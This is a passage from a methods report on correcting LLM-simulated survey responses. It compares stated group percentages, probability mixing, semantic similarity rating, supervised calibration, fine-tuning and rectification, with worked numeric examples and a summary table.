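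The stated averages were least accurate for the most ideological groups, especially very conservative people. Pollsters may most want to capture the strong opinions of these groups. Reminding the model that a distribution need not be symmetrical made the averages slightly less accurate. The model was also trained on data from after the survey's publication, so it may have seen some of the results.

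A much larger comparison had less clear results on opinion scales. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) produced 32 million simulated answers with ten open models, eight answer formats and four surveys. Their models stated percentages for each individual persona, which the researchers then averaged within groups. They measured error in vote choice by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to a different option to match the human data. Having the models state percentages instead of picking one option reduced this distance by an estimated 5 points for the 2016 US election, 11 for the 2017 German election and 1 for the 2025 German election.

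However, stated percentages did slightly worse than single choices on seven questions about social and cultural change, the only questions in the comparison with a five-point opinion scale. The best evidence that stated percentages help with such scales therefore comes from Gong and colleagues, who asked about groups rather than individuals.

Ahnert and colleagues also advise against reading answers from token probabilities, which sharpening normally requires. First-token probabilities did very badly on the German elections, which had nine or ten options, but about as well as single choices on the US election and the opinion scale. When the researchers reversed the options or replaced them with letters, the larger models' most likely answers by this measure agreed across versions with a kappa of only 0.27, compared with 0.74 when the models had to pick an option. This sensitivity is another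 reason to average over several option orders before applying an exponent. Having the models reason before answering did not consistently help.

Stated group percentages contain no individual respondents, so a researcher cannot ask follow-up questions, see how answers to different questions are related, or show half the sample a message.

### Mixing stated percentages with answer probabilities

A model's stated percentages and its own answers often disagree about which option is most popular. Liu and colleagues therefore combine them:

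mix = *w* · (token probabilities) + (1 − *w*) · (stated percentages).

Liu and colleagues choose the weight *w* to keep the mix close to the stated percentages, with a penalty whenever the mix's top option differs from the answer the model would give. They fit *w* without human data, but used human answers to set the strength of the penalty.

Suppose that, for the woman from Ohio, the model gives "a great deal" a token probability of 0.30, "only some" 0.60 and the third answer 0.10, and that it states percentages of 50, 35 and 15 for people like her. When *w* is 1/3, "a great deal" and "only some" tie at 43 percent each. The mix has then raised the strong answer from 30 to 43 percent, but a smaller *w* would put it ahead of "only some" and break the rule that the model's own answer must stay in front. If the model's own answer is too mild, the rule therefore prevents the mix from replacing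 it with the stronger one.

Averaged over six models and three sets of questions, the mix agreed with the model's own leading answer 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.6 percent for the stated percentages. But it was further from the human answers, with a total variation distance of 33.8 percent instead of 28.8 percent. The stated percentages alone are therefore better for a researcher who wants only an accurate topline.

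Judging by entropy would lead to the opposite choice. As a share of the maximum, entropy was 0.75 for people, 0.32 for the token probabilities, 0.85 for the stated percentages and 0.73 for the mix. The mix showed nearly the same amount of disagreement as people did, but it put more probability on the wrong options.

Liu and colleagues also tested temperatures from 0 to 2 on the token probabilities, which makes theirs a rare direct comparison between an exponent and another method. Their main score is the rate of agreement with the model's own leading answer minus the distance from the human answers. Temperature does not change the leading answer, so any change in the score comes from the distance. For Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4.1 on a set of contentious US questions, the average score rose from 0.39 at temperature 0 (an infinite exponent) to 0.53 at temperature 2 (an exponent of 1/2), as the distance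 fell from 61 to 47 percent. Sharpening the probabilities therefore lowered the score, while flattening raised it, and the mix scored higher than either at every temperature.

### Rating written answers by their meaning

Semantic similarity rating, the method that Maier and colleagues developed for their simulated shoppers, avoids asking for a number at all. It works in five steps:

1. The model plays a consumer with a given age, income and so on, looks at a product description and writes a short reply about how likely it is to buy the product.
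2. A second model turns the reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The researcher makes embeddings of five anchor statements, one for each point on the scale, from unlikely to likely to buy.
4. A formula called cosine similarity measures how close the reply is to each anchor.
5. The researcher subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from all of them and rescales the results to sum to 1.

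Suppose a reply has similarities of 0.30, 0.34, 0.40, 0.48 and 0.44 to the five anchors. Subtracting the lowest, 0.30, from each leaves 0, 0.04, 0.10, 0.18 and 0.14, and rescaling these to a total of 100 percent gives 0, 9, 22, 39 and 30 percent. Maier and colleagues averaged such distributions over six sets of anchors.

They left the temperature applied to these percentages at 1, and a quick test suggested that the best values were close to 1. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 (an exponent of 2) would raise option 4 from 39 to 51 percent but option 5 only from 30 to 31 percent.

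Semantic similarity rating brought simulated answers much closer to human ones on 57 surveys of personal care products with 9,300 real participants. Maier and colleagues scored each distribution as 1 minus the largest gap between the simulated and human cumulative shares. GPT-4o's average score rose from 0.26 when the model gave a number directly to 0.88 with the method, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 0.39 to 0.80. The correlation between the simulated and human product rankings also rose, from about 80 to 90 percent of the maximum that noise in the human data allows.

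Much of the improvement came from letting the model write a reply before rating. When each model wrote a reply and then converted it into a single number with the help of some examples, GPT-4o scored 0.72 and Gemini 0.59. GPT-4o's average rating was 2.96 when it was asked for a number directly and 3.67 when it wrote first, compared with 4.0 among real people. The model and its safety training were the same in both cases, so the request for a number must explain much of the moderation in these surveys.

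The remaining improvement is harder to interpret because the arithmetic spreads every reply over several options. Simulated respondents can therefore look realistically varied even if they all write much the same thing. Leaving out the consumers' demographic details raised Gemini's distribution score to 0.91 but cut its ranking performance from 92 to 50 percent, so the better-looking distribution contained much less information about the products.

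Another weakness is that Maier and colleagues, who work for PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, adjusted the anchors by hand to suit the same 57 surveys. They expect the method to do worse on topics that people discuss less online than toothpaste. They did not test it on political questions, where a safety-tuned model might write a balanced paragraph instead of taking a side. That paragraph would be most similar to the anchors for the middle of the scale.

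### Calibrating with human distributions

Researchers who have some human data should first compare the language model with an ordinary statistical model. In the vaccine study, a regression on the same six personal traits, tested on people whose answers were not used to fit it, came closer to the human answers than the best language model did. Its Wasserstein distances on the two questions were 0.16 and 0.08, compared with 0.38 and 0.18 for the language model. But such a regression needs human answers to the question being studied, so the case for the methods below is strongest when researchers have few of those answers or only have answers to other questions.

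Supervised calibration fits a rule that converts a model's probabilities into estimates of the share of people who choose each answer. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) treat each answer option as a separate training example. If the model gives an option 60 percent and 25 percent of people choose it, those two numbers form one example. A regression fitted to these pairs then predicts the human shares on new questions, and the researchers rescale the predictions to sum to 1. Raising the probabilities to an exponent is a more restricted version of this method, with one adjustable number instead of a flexible curve.

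Kambhatla and colleagues tested calibration with 15 models on 92 questions from three surveys. It brought the distributions closer to the human ones in 94.8 percent of settings, by an average of 16.3 points on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. One to ten human distributions, each from one group on one question, were often enough to get most of the benefit. Percentages stated by the models started much closer to the human distributions than repeated single answers did, so they improved less, from 81 to 86 points, compared with 64 to 85 for the repeated answers.

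Some of this success may come from discarding the model's answers. The study combined five main models with three ways of obtaining a distribution. On the World Values Survey questions without a persona, nine of the 15 combinations ended with the same score, 80.3, after starting between 46.5 and 75.3. Those regressions most likely learned to predict the same share for every option, which gives an even distribution after rescaling. Such a correction reduces the average error of a badly over-concentrated model, but it also removes every difference between groups and every strong majority. Kambhatla and colleagues themselves warn of over-smoothing.

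Accuracy can fall for groups that the model already matched well. With stated percentages, the average score for Central Africa rose from 69.7 to 81.1, while the score for Australia and New Zealand fell from 85.6 to 82.6.

The regression also doesn't account for how strong each option is, so it cannot undo a penalty on strong answers unless the researcher adds each option's position on the scale as a second input. The smaller Llama models often refused to play a member of an identity group, which left no answers to calibrate. Calibrating toplines directly, as Bang and colleagues did, avoids the first problem but requires human totals for the question itself.

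### Fine-tuning on survey answers

In principle, fine-tuning can correct any of the five errors, because it can also change which option is most probable. It beat a fitted temperature in Jo's experiment, but Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) had less success with it in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*. They compared two kinds of fine-tuning with plain demographic prompts, using three small open models and GPT-4o mini. The first kind used earlier answers from the same survey's participants. The second used a separate collection of 3,229 questions and trained the model's first-token probabilities to match the answer shares of 22 groups.

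The table gives the error in the simulated average as a percentage of the true average.

| Method | Daily calories | Living standard compared with parents' | Supreme Court's political neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic prompt | 88 | 48 | 31 |
| Fine-tuning on the same survey | 7 | 34 | 63 |
| Fine-tuning on group shares | 181 | 45 | 33 |

Fine-tuning on the same survey worked well for calories, where the training data included each person's answer to the same question on another day. Reusing that earlier answer gave an error of 8 percent, so the model added little. On the two opinion questions, the training data covered different questions, and fine-tuning made one average better and the other much worse. This shows that fine-tuning on some opinion questions can fail on others, but two questions are too few to generalize from, and an average does not show how many people gave strong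 answers.

### Rectifying a topline with a small human sample

Rectification leaves the simulated answers alone and corrects the estimate made from them. The researcher puts the question to a small random sample of real people, simulates the same people, and uses the difference to estimate the model's error. Krsteski and colleagues tested this version:

estimate = λ · S + (*h* − λ · *s*),

where S is the simulated share in the full set of personas, *h* is the human share in the small sample and *s* is the simulated share for those same people. The weight λ runs from 0, which ignores the simulation, to 1, which uses it fully.

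In an invented example, a researcher wants to know what percentage of people strongly oppose or strongly support a policy. Of 10,000 personas, 8 percent give one of these answers. In a random sample of 100 real people, 30 do, but only 10 of their personas do. The model's estimate is therefore 20 points too low in the sample, and with λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 8 + (30 − 10) = 28 percent.

The best λ depends on how well the simulation predicts which people hold strong views. Suppose 8 of the 10 personas that gave strong answers represent people who also gave strong answers. The variance of the human answers is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, the variance of the simulated answers is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, and their covariance is 0.08 − 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.05. The λ that minimizes the estimate's sampling error is about 0.05/0.09, or 0.55 after a small adjustment for the sizes of the two samples. The estimate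 is then 0.55 × 8 + (30 − 0.55 × 10) = 28.9 percent.

Combining the 100 human answers with 10,000 simulated ones gives a margin of error of 8.4 points, compared with 9.0 for the human answers alone. Surveying about 15 more people, for a total of 115, would give the same precision without a simulation.

The gains that Krsteski and colleagues measured were usually smaller. The uncorrected simulations had errors of 35 to 86 percent in the average, which fell to 3 to 5 percent with 100 human answers and the best λ. But a survey of those 100 people alone would also have had no systematic error. Adding the simulation was equivalent to surveying 1 to 14 more people. The best λ averaged 0.15 for calories, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court question, so the estimates depended almost entirely on the human answers. Using the simulation fully, with λ = 1, gave less precise results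 than using the human answers alone.

A researcher who can collect more human answers should use most of them for rectification. With 1,000 human answers, Krsteski and colleagues got the lowest error by using 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for rectification. The two sets must not overlap, because testing a model on people whose answers it was trained on makes it look more accurate than it is.

An estimate can be accurate for the whole sample but wrong for groups within it. After one correction for the whole sample, the error in the calorie estimate fell from 13.9 to 8.7 percent for men but rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent for women. Correcting each group separately would require enough human answers from each. The correction also leaves the individual simulated answers unchanged. In the invented example, 92 percent of the personas still give moderate answers, so a campaign that tests a message on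 them would be testing it on an audience more moderate than the real public.

### Methods and errors compared

The table combines the experimental results with what follows from how each method works. "Topline" means the method corrects the total but not the individual answers, and "untested" means the evidence described here does not settle the matter.

| Method | Human data needed | Flattening | Pull to the middle | Over-concentration | Shift | Missing answers | Direct comparison with an exponent |
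|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | Some, to fit α | Yes, above 1, if the order of options is right | No, if a moderate option leads | Partly, below 1 | No | No | – |
| Third-person wording | None | Untested | Untested | Partly, on some questions | Partly, on some questions | Untested | None |
| Stated group percentages | None | No, adds a little | Untested | Yes | Partly | Untested | None with a fitted α |
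| Mix of stated percentages and token probabilities | Some, to set the penalty | Untested | Partly, but a leading moderate option stays ahead | Yes | Partly, but the leading option stays the same | No | Yes, at set temperatures (Liu and colleagues) |
| Semantic similarity rating | Some, to adjust the anchors | No | Yes, for purchase intent | Yes, for purchase intent | Partly | Untested | Only as a setting within the method |
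| Supervised calibration | One to ten group distributions, or more | Yes | No, if it ignores the options' positions | Yes, but may smooth too much | No | No | None |
| Fine-tuning | About a thousand questions or many individual answers | Possible | Possible | Possible | Mixed results | Untested | Yes, with a fitted temperature (Jo) |
| Rectification | About 100 answers to the same question | Topline | Topline | Topline | Topline | Topline, if blocked answers count as a category | None |
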